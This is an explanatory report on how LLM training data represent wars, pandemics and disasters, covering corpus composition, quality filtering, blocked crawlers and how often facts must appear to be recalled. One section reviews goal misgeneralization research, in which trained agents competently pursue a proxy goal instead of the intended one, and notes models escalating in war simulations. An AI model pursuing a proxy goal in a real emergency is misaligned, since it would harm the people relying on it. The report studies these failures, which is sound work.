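# How well AI training data represent wars, pandemics and other rare catastrophes

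## What it means for training data to cover a crisis

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text, including a good deal about wars, epidemics, earthquakes and other disasters. Developers also use these models to build AI agents, which can search the web, run software, send messages or operate equipment through a computer. Governments and companies may come to rely on such agents in severe emergencies, when conditions differ most from the ordinary days on which most testing takes place. How the agents behave in an emergency may therefore depend on how well their training data represent rare catastrophes.

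*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure such as electricity networks, argues that AI systems have a limited role during a crisis because they help people make sense of events but struggle with new situations that differ from their training and for which there is little historical data. Crises are, however, among the most written-about subjects. Whether that writing supplies the missing data depends on how a model learns from text and on what the text contains.

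### How a language model is trained

A language model is a program that estimates which token (a word or fragment of a word) comes next in a text, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the model by adjusting these weights in stages, each using a different kind of data.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model works through the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text crawled mostly from the web, and predicts each next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models documents six openly released models, describes this stage as the source of most of a model's knowledge. A corpus runs to trillions of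 tokens, and no person reads all of it. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that automated collection on this scale leaves developers unsure what their own data contain.

Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions badly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. Given the line "Draft an evacuation order for the harbor district", it may add more items, as if the line came from a to-do list. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, corrects this by training the model on pairs of instructions and example answers. One pair might consist of that line and a well-written evacuation order.

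In preference training, people rank several answers to the same request, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization takes less computation because it adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, without a reward model. In both methods, the data record which answer a judge preferred. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labelers among the weaknesses of the approach. Presumably few of these labelers have run an emergency operations center.

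In the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks, the model acts in an environment such as a sealed-off computer, a search engine or a simulated customer. A verifier, usually a program that checks the result, scores the outcome, and the training program favors whatever behavior succeeded. The K2 Team trained separate copies of its largest model in five domains (search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with abstention) and then merged the copies. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which reports on another fully open project, describes data concentrated on mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and neither project's list includes emergency response.

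That absence matters because reinforcement learning can reshape only the attempts that a model already makes, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage. If a model never proposes evacuating a town before the forecast is certain, no verifier can reward it for doing so, and the proposal has to come from earlier stages of training. Together, the instructions, preference judgments and reinforcement-learning tasks make up the post-training data. The boundary between these data and the pretraining corpus has blurred somewhat. The K2 Team, for instance, added records of agents at work to a late phase of pretraining, and models generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of its pretraining text.

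### Distribution shift and goals that come apart

A trained system meets its real test when it leaves the conditions of its training. Researchers call the difference distribution shift. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets for studying the problem, treat training data as a mixture of domains, which may be hospitals, regions or years. In their notation

P_train = Σ q_d P_d,

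where P_d describes the cases that arise in domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the training data. Deployment mixes domains in different shares. Sometimes a domain that matters in deployment had a share of zero in training, so the system has to cope with something wholly new. Sometimes the domain was present but small. The boundary is not sharp, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, since a domain may appear in training at a very low frequency. Most kinds of catastrophe probably fall in that awkward region.

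A model can perform poorly on cases that are rare or missing in its training data. One model in *WILDS* classified land use from satellite images with 55.3 percent accuracy in the Americas and 32.8 percent in Africa, although both regions appeared in its training data. But Koh and colleagues also examined datasets in which differences between training and test data caused no appreciable drop in performance, including street scenes from different locations and product reviews from different years, and left them out of the benchmark. Knowing that a crisis differs from the training data is therefore not enough to predict how a system will perform in it.

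*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes two forms of poor performance under distribution shift. In capability misgeneralization, the system becomes incompetent. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* describes failures of this type, such as doing nothing, falling back on brittle routines or repeating an earlier response. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

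In the standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where a character dodges obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was at the far right-hand end of every training level, and the agent learned to play well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had required the same moves throughout training, so the reward had never distinguished between them.

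In ordinary work, different goals often lead to the same actions. An AI agent that keeps a hospital supplied might learn to follow the usual purchasing pattern rather than to meet patients' needs. Both goals lead to the same orders until a flood shuts down the usual supplier, so no one would notice the difference beforehand.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why rarity makes this worse. Suppose the total reward in each situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of training situations in which the intended goal and a stand-in goal (a proxy) call for different behavior. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of these situations and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training doesn't find the perfect agent but stops within some margin ε of the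 best average reward. If α ≤ ε, the proxy-pursuing agent falls within that margin, so training can end with it. The theorem proves that this outcome is possible but doesn't establish how likely it is.

Their experiments suggest that it happens readily, at least in small worlds. They trained agents in three maze games while varying α from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary random sampling of levels, agents in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until about 10 percent of levels exposed the conflict. In the third, 1 percent was enough. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when 2 percent of levels had randomly placed coins. The threshold evidently depends on the game, so none of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a language model.

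A different training method did better. It selects the situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, so the agent practices the rare conflicts far more often than it would by chance. When these conflicts were extremely rare, the weaker versions of the method also failed, and when there were none, only a version that could generate them succeeded.

The CoinRun agent trained on automatically generated levels with a wide variety of layouts, obstacles and enemies. This variety taught it to run and jump in unfamiliar levels but not to seek the coin, because the coin's position never varied in training. Similarly, a large and diverse training set can lack the particular kind of variation that a crisis brings.

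Later training does not necessarily undo what a model learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one colored shape and then, in most cases, retrained them to seek another. They tested the agents in mazes with pairs of objects that no training maze had paired as rival goals. The agents chose consistently enough that a simple scoring system predicted the preferred object in about 90 percent of unseen pairs, and a preference for features of the first goal persisted after retraining. If anything similar holds for language models, a small set of emergency exercises at the end of training would work against habits formed in all the earlier training.

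That condition is far from certain. These agents were small networks trained only on mazes and platforms, whereas a language model has been trained on many accounts of what people want in an emergency and might infer the intended goal from them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem for any learning system, so language models could in principle have it too. Whether their training data protect them depends partly on what those data contain.

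### Documents, events and decisions

One measure of how well a corpus covers crises is document coverage, the amount of text it contains about them. A corpus with a million articles about a single flood would score very high on this measure.

Event coverage is the number of different crises, and kinds of crisis, that the text describes. This corpus covers one flood, in one valley, under one government, and another million articles about the same flood would not increase its event coverage. A model trained on it could learn the height of the water and the name of the mayor extremely well, but could not distinguish the features of floods in general from those specific to that river.

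Decision coverage is the extent to which the data contain the decision contexts of crises. A decision context is what a decision-maker knows, does not know, can do and must decide at a given moment. Suppose a million articles about a flood report that the mayor ordered an evacuation at nine in the evening, that the levee failed at midnight and that forty people died. At six o'clock, the duty officer had two conflicting forecasts, a river gauge that had stopped transmitting and a nursing home that would take four hours to empty, and she remembered last year's false alarm. She could order the evacuation, warn people to be ready, send someone to look at the gauge, or wait. An agent assisting her would be working in that situation, which three pages of the duty log would describe and the million articles may leave out entirely.

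A small amount of text can also cover many events and decisions. For example, duty logs from fifty different emergencies would add very little text but contain hundreds of moments of choice. Documents vary in how much decision coverage they provide. An official inquiry that reconstructs who knew what at a given time provides a good deal, while a tenth-anniversary commemorative article provides almost none.

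### Two claims about the written record

People who think about this question tend towards one of two positions, and each deserves its strongest statement.

The abundance claim is that the written record of catastrophe is vast and that models learn general lessons from it. Besides news, the record includes inquiries, memoirs, epidemiology, military doctrine, engineering reports and emergency manuals, some of which reconstruct decisions hour by hour. Pretraining also favors patterns that recur across accounts of floods, sieges and outbreaks, because they help predict the next word far more often than the details of any one event do. For example, early reports are often wrong, supplies run short and delay does harm. On this view, a model does not need to have been trained on a particular crisis to apply these lessons to it. Hindsight even helps, because accounts written afterwards include the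 outcome, and a reader of raw logs could not tell good choices from bad ones.

Rogers argues in *Changing the World by Changing the Data* (2021) that anything short of all human speech and writing is a sample, and that size does not make a sample representative, since access to technology is unequal and much talk stays inside closed platforms. Rogers is replying to an anonymous reviewer's extreme view that training sets have grown so large that they are "the entire data universe" rather than a sample. The reply applies especially to crises, because people make many of their hardest decisions in phone calls, radio traffic and closed meetings, which seldom reach the web.

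The hindsight claim holds that text about crises is mostly retrospective and repetitive, and seldom shows the choices an agent would face. Writers who know the ending select the facts that led to it. They leave out options nobody took and warnings that proved false, and they make what was a guess at the time look like a foregone conclusion. Adding documents does not help, because they retell the same few events in the same way. A model's fluency can then be deceptive. Stoltz and colleagues cite a small model that reproduced the wording of 223 questions from a mathematics test, a sign that it had memorized material meant to measure reasoning.

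The hindsight claim also concerns emphasis. In the war simulations of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), all the models but one showed little de-escalation, even in neutral scenarios. The paper suggests that scholars of international relations write mostly about how nations escalate, and that the models may have absorbed this bias. It does not test this explanation, and the models are now old. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would mean that even a large literature can teach models the wrong lesson.

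Rogers gives evidence on rarity that either side can use. A 2019 language model learned common irregular verbs within 10 million tokens, but after 30 billion it still struggled with a rare grammatical pattern, the limits on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. Defenders of abundant data can answer that 30 billion tokens is a tiny corpus by present standards. Their opponents can answer that more text helps only if it contains the rare thing, and that it may not contain a tail event (one so rare or extreme that few or no examples exist).

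Both sides agree that document coverage is high. They disagree about what another thousand accounts of a familiar disaster would add, and about how far lessons from one disaster apply to another. Ten cases are relevant to this disagreement.

Counts of open web corpora measure how much text there is about wars, pandemics and disasters, and experiments on the frequency of facts measure how much repetition improves accuracy. A comparison of twenty-two conflict zones shows which wars have little coverage, by region and language. COVID-19 is a real example of a single event that produced a huge amount of text. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 left both records from the time and decades of retelling, so one can compare the context in which leaders made decisions with later accounts. Research on disaster myths, which are widespread beliefs that field studies contradict, such as mass panic, provides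 a test of whether models learn errors from their training data.

Other cases test transfer. To measure cross-event generalization, researchers train classifiers of emergency tweets on some disasters and test them on a different one. They test weather models on gray swans, extreme events that are plausible but unobserved, in this case hurricanes stronger than any in the training data. Researchers also search for emergencies in post-training data, from which models learn to act, and consider whether synthetic scenarios, crisis situations generated by a model or simulator, could supply what is missing. The abundance claim depends most on the assumption that an unprecedented crisis has familiar parts and that a model can combine them. Studies of compositional generalization examine this assumption by testing whether models can handle new situations made of parts that appeared separately in training.

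## Counting wars, pandemics and disasters in open web corpora

A corpus of a trillion words is too long for anyone to read, so researchers read a sample of the pages, train a small model to sort them by subject, or count phrases. They can do this only with published corpora. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) notes that the developers of GPT-4 and similar commercial systems have disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. The available figures therefore come from open corpora, most of which derive from Common Crawl, a foundation's archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

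### Samples, classifiers and phrase counts

The simplest method is to draw 1,000 pages at random, read them and count those about a crisis. If 30 qualify, the share in the whole corpus is about 3 percent, give or take one percentage point. That margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the corpus, so 1,000 pages work as well for a corpus of 24 trillion tokens as for a small one. But a sample of this size is little use for rare subjects. If one page in a million is about explosions at chemical plants, 1,000 pages will almost certainly include none.

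A topic classifier, a small model that has learned from labeled examples, can label every page. Its mistakes matter most when the subject is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of pages are about war, and that a classifier recognizes 90 percent of them but also mislabels 1 percent of all other pages as war. It will report a share of 1.9 percent, almost double the truth. In general, if p is the true share, r the proportion of war pages that the classifier recognizes and f the proportion of other pages that it mislabels, the reported share is

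s = r p + f (1 − p),

so that p = (s − f) / (r − f). Researchers can estimate r and f only by comparing the classifier's labels with labels they trust, which usually means paying people to label a sample.

Researchers can count phrases in a corpus without labeling its documents. Elazar and colleagues counted words and phrases in ten corpora, totaling more than 35 terabytes, by splitting the work among many processors and adding up the results. They also built a search index that lists the documents containing each word. Their sixteen analyses cover topics such as document length, duplicates, personal information and toxic language. Researchers could use the same tools to count crises, but the analyses don't include such a count because none of them sorts documents by subject.

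*Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) uses a faster structure, the suffix array, to search an archive of 1.357 billion news articles. A suffix array lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the characters that follow each position, so all occurrences of "state of emergency" form one unbroken block. A computer finds the start of the block by looking at the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. It finds the end in the same way, and the distance between the two is the number of occurrences. For a text of four trillion characters, roughly the size of this archive, each search takes about 42 halvings. The median query over the whole archive took 6.5 milliseconds.

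The method matches exact characters, so a search for "war" also finds "software", "award" and "toward". Adding a space on each side of "war" excludes these words, but the search still counts "price war" and misses "invasion", "shelling" and words for war in other languages. Phrase counts therefore work well for a named event, such as a particular hurricane, but badly for a kind of event.

### The crisis share of a web corpus

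In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) classified the 200 billion tokens left after they removed junk and duplicates from 1.6 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Their system, WebOrganizer, gives every page one of 24 topics, such as Health or Politics, and one of 24 formats, such as News Article, Tutorial or Personal Blog.

To choose the categories, the researchers reviewed web directories, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's subject structure, and drafted definitions. They then had Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters, sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after looking at the results. Running so large a model on the entire corpus would have cost too much, so they trained classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained the classifiers first on a million pages labeled by a much smaller version of Llama, and then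 on 80,000 pages labeled by the large version.

On test pages, the topic classifier agreed with the large model 93.5 percent of the time and the format classifier 91.8 percent. In the worst category, agreement was 87.1 percent for topics and 80.5 percent for formats. Wettig and colleagues calculated these figures only for pages on which the large model was at least 75 percent confident, which excludes about one page in seven for topics and one in five for formats. They did not compare the classifiers with human readers. The results show that the small models copy the large one well, but they do not include the r and f needed to count rare pages.

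Politics makes up 7.9 percent of the corpus, Health 6.5 percent and History 2.3 percent. Among the formats, News Article makes up 9.0 percent. There is no category for war or disaster, so the share of crisis text can only be inferred from broader categories. Politics includes geopolitics, but also election campaigns and protests. History includes geography, archaeology and detailed descriptions of tourist destinations, and Health includes wellness and veterinary science. An article about a tsunami would probably go under Science & Technology, and one about a sunken ferry under Transportation. Each page is labeled only with its most prominent topic, so an account of a hospital going bankrupt during an epidemic could end up in Finance & Business.

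Politics, Health and History add up to 16.7 percent. That is a generous upper limit on the share of pages about crises, because the pages in these categories that cover other subjects far outnumber the crisis pages in other categories.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, publishes a scheme of 17 broad topics, including one for conflict, war and peace and another for disasters, accidents and emergencies. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, Kuzman and Ljubešić (2024) used the language model GPT-4o to apply this scheme to 21,000 news texts drawn at random from web corpora in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian. Sport was the largest topic, at about 15 percent of the texts. The smallest were weather, at less than 1 percent, and religion and labor, at less than 2 percent each. War and disaster presumably each made up between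 2 and 15 percent.

They also compared the labels with a human annotator's on 1,129 texts. The model's F1 score, which combines the errors of missing a topic and of assigning it wrongly, was about 0.72, where 1 is perfect. The model agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Much of the disagreement probably comes from articles that fit several topics, such as a report on peace talks, which could be labeled politics or war.

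In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) applied a classifier from the same project to the news in their 2024 crawl of 38.1 million texts in seven South Slavic languages. Only sport, politics, business, culture and human interest reached 10 percent of news in any of the languages. War and disaster therefore each stayed below 10 percent in all seven, even though a major war was under way in Ukraine.

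Combining these results gives a rough estimate of how much of a web corpus is war and disaster news. If war and disaster each account for 2 to 10 percent of news, together they account for 4 to 20 percent. News articles are 9.0 percent of WebOrganizer's corpus, so war and disaster news would be about 0.4 to 1.8 percent of it. This estimate applies proportions from Catalan, Greek and the South Slavic languages to a largely English corpus, and the classifiers make mistakes, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. It also leaves out epidemics, which IPTC files under health, and non-news texts such as histories, memoirs and medical papers.

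No one appears to have published the share of any major pretraining corpus that is about wars, pandemics and disasters. Based on the available evidence, it could be anywhere from about 0.4 percent, counting news alone, to about 17 percent. A share in the low single digits seems most likely, since crises make up a minority of the text even within the topics that include them.

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus from the company Essential AI, contains 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. At 0.4 percent, the bottom of the range, roughly 90 million of these documents would be about crises. The claim that crisis text is abundant is therefore right about document coverage on any of these estimates.

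The same corpus could narrow the range with little work. Essential AI labeled each document with up to three levels of subject code from a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal system (5 for science, 51 for mathematics, 512 for algebra). Its researchers say that writing a filter for a subject takes less than 15 minutes, and they used one to find that mathematics makes up less than 0.5 percent of Common Crawl. Because mathematics is rare but improves a model's reasoning, several teams have built special collections of it, one with 264 billion tokens, and teams have done the same for code and medicine. A similar query for crises would still need a hand-labeled sample to correct its errors. It also could not identify which documents record a decision as someone faced it, because the codes describe only subject matter.

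### How quality filters change the mix

After cleaning, developers usually score the remaining pages and train only on the best. Wettig and colleagues applied two common filters separately to their 200 billion tokens and kept about 29 billion each time. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small model that predicts how a larger model would rate a page's educational value. The DCLM filter is a simple classifier that gives higher scores to text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives the percentage share of selected categories before and after filtering.

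| Category | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics (topic) | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Health (topic) | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| History (topic) | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| News Article (format) | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Knowledge Article (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Audio Transcript (format) | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

Both filters increase the shares of the three topics most likely to contain crises, so filtering probably raises the share of text about crises. But they lower the share of news, which journalists write as events unfold, and raise the share of Knowledge Articles, which include encyclopedia entries and similar reference text, most of it written later. Because each filter discards about six-sevenths of the tokens, the shares in the table understate the absolute losses. FineWeb-Edu reduced news articles from about 18 billion tokens to about 2 billion, and history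 from 4.6 billion to 2.6 billion.

The FineWeb-Edu filter removes about nine-tenths of the news and less than half of the history, which gives some support to the hindsight claim. The DCLM filter is a partial exception because it doubles the share of audio transcripts, which include interviews and court hearings, and raises the share of comment sections from 8.3 to 12.4 percent. Some of this text contains the words of people who were present. A court hearing may reconstruct what an official knew on a certain night in more detail than any newspaper did.

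Developers choose filters for reasons that have little to do with crises, such as test scores. Wettig and colleagues evaluated models with a billion parameters on nine standard tests of subjects such as school science and everyday common sense. Models trained on unfiltered text averaged 51.6 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for text filtered with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1 percent with DCLM. The researchers also trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two of the tests. The predicted best mixture cut news articles to 3.1 percent of the text and audio transcripts to 0.1 percent. A developer who used it would remove nearly all the transcripts without considering their value in an emergency.

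### News archives and blocked crawlers

Lazzaroni and colleagues indexed CC-News, Common Crawl's separate news collection, which runs from August 2016 to April 2026 and contains an estimated 1.19 trillion tokens. Its crawler finds articles through publishers' feeds and site maps, so it favors outlets that maintain them, and it cannot access paywalled articles.

The published counts cover nine search terms over 48 hours in June 2022, and only one term is the name of a crisis. "Covid" appeared in 86,453 articles, compared with 37,189 for "inflation" and 8,080 for "Vladimir Putin". The total number of articles for the two days is not reported, but if volume was between the archive's monthly average of 11.6 million articles and its peak of 18.1 million, about 7 to 11 percent contained "Covid". These articles were not necessarily about the pandemic, since a single mention was enough to be counted.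 The count may also be too low, because an exact search for "Covid" misses "COVID" and "coronavirus".

*Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compares CC-News with GDELT, a database that monitors news worldwide and automatically codes the events it reports. In the first half of 2023, CC-News collected 103.9 million articles and GDELT 96.4 million, but they shared only 4,626 web domains, about 5 percent of all the domains found in either. CC-News also contained more than 92,000 pages from Nike, most of them product announcements and press releases. Counts of the same crisis could therefore be quite different in news archives of similar size.

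The volume of CC-News peaked in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from about the middle of 2023. Lazzaroni and colleagues link the drop to publishers blocking Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in robots.txt, a file that sets which pages crawlers may read. Many publishers revised these files after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023 and Google announced a similar control in September. The timing fits roughly, but Lazzaroni and colleagues have not compared each publisher's rules with its article count and do not claim to have proved the cause.

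For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025 and found that 9.5 percent barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. News outlets blocked crawlers much more often. Of 3,668 outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources, 34.2 percent barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent barred it, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. Because the news figures are for GPTBot, they are only indirect evidence of what an open corpus loses.

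In FineWeb, a widely used corpus of filtered Common Crawl text, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46 percent in the 2020 release to 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the text's educational quality, however. The share that met the FineWeb-Edu threshold rose from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent afterwards. An overall quality score can therefore hold steady even as the share of careful reporting falls.

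Open corpora may therefore draw on different sources for crises since 2023 than for earlier ones, with fewer outlets that check their facts. However, the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post, Le Monde and several other papers allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking other crawlers, so an estimate from open data could understate the news available to a developer that pays for it.

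### Many articles about few events

Millions of documents about crises may contain much less information than a reader would expect, most obviously because many are copies. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a corpus that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model, were exact duplicates. The share was more than 60 percent in The Pile, whose creators deliberately repeated some sources. Lazzaroni and colleagues left duplicates in their news archive so that others could study how stories spread. One agency report that hundreds of newspapers reprint therefore counts hundreds of times.

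Removing exact copies is easy, and the developers of many corpora do it. Articles that describe the same event in different words remain. Survey statisticians face the same difficulty when they interview several people in one household, whose answers tend to agree. They calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the ones they have:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) r).

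Here n is the number of articles, m is the number about each event, and r is the correlation between two articles about the same event. When r is 0, articles about one event differ as much as articles about different events, and each counts in full. When r is 1, all articles about an event contain the same information. For 10,000 articles about a single event with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.5), which is almost exactly 2.

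So a reader would learn about as much about floods in general from 10,000 articles about one flood as from two articles about unrelated floods. Another million articles about the same flood would hardly help, since the effective size for a single event cannot exceed 1/r. The number of events matters much more, as the table shows for a fixed total of 10,000 articles.

| Events covered | Articles per event | Effective size, r = 0.5 | Effective size, r = 0.1 |
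|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 198 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,818 | 5,263 |

Defenders of the abundance claim could fairly reply that the formula describes how precisely one can estimate an average, such as the typical delay before an evacuation order, whereas a language model learns many different things from a text. The correlation also depends on what one wants to learn. It is close to 1 for the height of the water, which every article reports in the same way, but it may be quite low for the way frightened people ask for help, because a nurse, a ferry captain and a shopkeeper in the same flood provide rather different examples.

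No one seems to have measured r for crisis text, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But the reply works only if the extra articles are by or about different people making different choices. Duty logs from many people in one disaster could have a fairly large effective size, while ten thousand summaries of the same official timeline would be close to the worst case.

### Kinds of emergency that have not appeared

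More events would still leave out some kinds of emergency altogether. The missing mass is the probability that the next event is of a kind the data have never shown. It may seem impossible to estimate, since the data contain no examples of the missing kinds, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way while breaking codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ f1 / n,

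where n is the number of events on record and f1 is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

If a record contains 40 emergencies and 12 kinds appear only once, the estimated chance that the next emergency will be of a kind not in the record is 12/40, or 30 percent. If each of the 40 had happened after the other 39, 12 of them would have been of a new kind, so about 30 percent is a reasonable guess for the emergency that actually comes next. With a record this small, the estimate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

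The estimate depends on whether a researcher counts emergencies or articles. Suppose these 40 emergencies produced 10,000 articles, with at least two about each one. If the researcher counts articles, no kind appears exactly once, so f1 and the estimate of the missing mass are both 0. The corpus then seems to cover every kind of emergency that could happen, although it still describes the same 40 emergencies. Reprinted articles have the same effect, which is one reason document coverage can make a record look more complete than it is.

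The estimate also depends on how finely one divides emergencies into kinds. If all floods count as one kind, few kinds will appear only once, but many more will if a flood during an epidemic counts as a separate kind from a flood after a dam failure. An agent that has to act needs fairly fine distinctions, because those two floods call for different decisions about shelters. The estimate further assumes that future emergencies come from the same mixture as past ones. New technologies, new cities and a changing climate alter that mixture, so the true figure is probably higher than the estimate. Web corpora add another bias because they omit emergencies that no one wrote about online, which are most likely in regions and languages with little text.

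### The worst event on record

The missing mass is a probability and does not account for harm. A new kind of emergency might be minor, and one of a familiar kind might be far larger than any before it. How much larger depends on the distribution of severity.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, most events are small, but a few are so large that they dominate the total. Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) describes wars this way, and *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics* (2021), by Marani and colleagues, does the same for epidemics. Human height, by contrast, has a thin-tailed distribution, so the tallest of a thousand people is not much taller than the tallest of a hundred.

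The power law is the standard example of a heavy tail. The probability that an event is worse than x is

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^a,

for every x above some minimum size x_min, where a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. Take a = 0.5 for illustration. An event must be four times as deadly to be half as likely. In a long record of such events, the total number of deaths would on average be only about twice the number in the single worst event. Anyone who calculated the typical severity would get a very different answer after adding or removing that one event.

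If 100 wars are on record and the process that generates them does not change, the next war has a 1 in 101 chance of breaking the record, because each of the 101 wars is equally likely to be the worst. This chance is the same whatever the shape of the tail, but the shape affects how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one. With a = 0.5, a war that breaks the record has a 71 percent chance of being at least twice as deadly as the previous worst, and a 32 percent chance of being at least ten times as deadly. With a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the chance of it being at least twice as deadly would be about 2 percent.

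A power law cannot continue forever, since no war or epidemic can kill more people than are alive, and the exponent for real events is uncertain because there are so few very large ones. A tenfold increase in deaths changes some decisions but not necessarily all of them. Triage in an overcrowded hospital follows similar rules at many scales. A plan that relies on help from neighboring regions works in a moderate epidemic, and text about moderate epidemics describes it working, but it fails in an epidemic that overwhelms those regions at the same time.

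Contemporary news covers an even shorter period than the historical record. CC-News spans less than ten years, and an event that happens on average once a century has about a 9 percent chance of occurring in that time. Those years happen to include a pandemic, so the archive has a very large number of articles written during one extreme event and none written during most others. Text about earlier extreme events has to come from other parts of a corpus, such as digitized documents and, much more often, accounts by people who already knew how the event ended.

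## How a model's accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in its training text

Ten thousand articles about one flood help a model remember the facts of that flood but teach it little about floods in general. Researchers have measured how much repetition helps. This matters for crises because a few famous wars make up a large part of the record, while many epidemics have left only a handful of pages.

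### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) reported the first large measurement in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They asked language models trivia questions and counted the training documents that could have taught the model each answer. To find these documents, they used entity linking, which matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. A search for exact wording would have missed most of the documents, since a text can state the same fact in many ways. For the question "Where was Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence.

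Linking the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The resulting counts are crude. The researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 questions, and found that 33 percent contained enough to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something useful. It does matter that both names appear, though, because among questions where fewer than five documents contained both, the number of documents mentioning only one did not predict accuracy.

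BLOOM, an openly released model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions with ten relevant documents in its training text and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000. Other models and a second set of questions showed the same pattern. Human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the obscure questions were not simply harder.

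Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents. A straight line through the two BLOOM figures gives

accuracy ≈ 15 + 10 log₁₀(n),

in percent, where n is the number of relevant documents. Each tenfold increase in n adds about ten percentage points.

One question about a famous war is where Germany signed the armistice of 1918 (Compiègne). One about an obscure epidemic is in which country the pilgrim who set off Yugoslavia's 1972 smallpox outbreak caught the disease (Iraq). If 10,000 documents in a corpus mention both the armistice and Compiègne, and ten mention both the outbreak and Iraq, the line predicts 55 percent accuracy for questions like the first and 25 percent for questions like the second. Another thousand such documents for each question would raise these figures to 55.4 and 45 percent. Raising accuracy by ten points would take 90,000 more documents for the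 armistice question but only 90 for the outbreak question.

The count is for each fact rather than each event, so even a famous war includes facts that rarely appear in the training text. Thousands of books name the general who ordered a retreat, but perhaps three documents record which reports he had read that evening. On the same line, accuracy is about 20 percent for a fact that appears in three documents. The context of a decision consists largely of such details, so a model may know a great deal about a war and still recall little of what its commanders knew at a given hour.

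### Removing the documents

To test whether the correlation between relevant documents and accuracy was causal, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a web corpus. They then trained a second copy after deleting all the relevant documents for a sample of questions, 100 from each range of relevant-document counts, which removed about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, both models did about equally poorly.

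The second model also trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had removed. On those questions, accuracy fell by a large amount for well-documented facts. This is fairly strong evidence that the documents themselves cause the higher accuracy.

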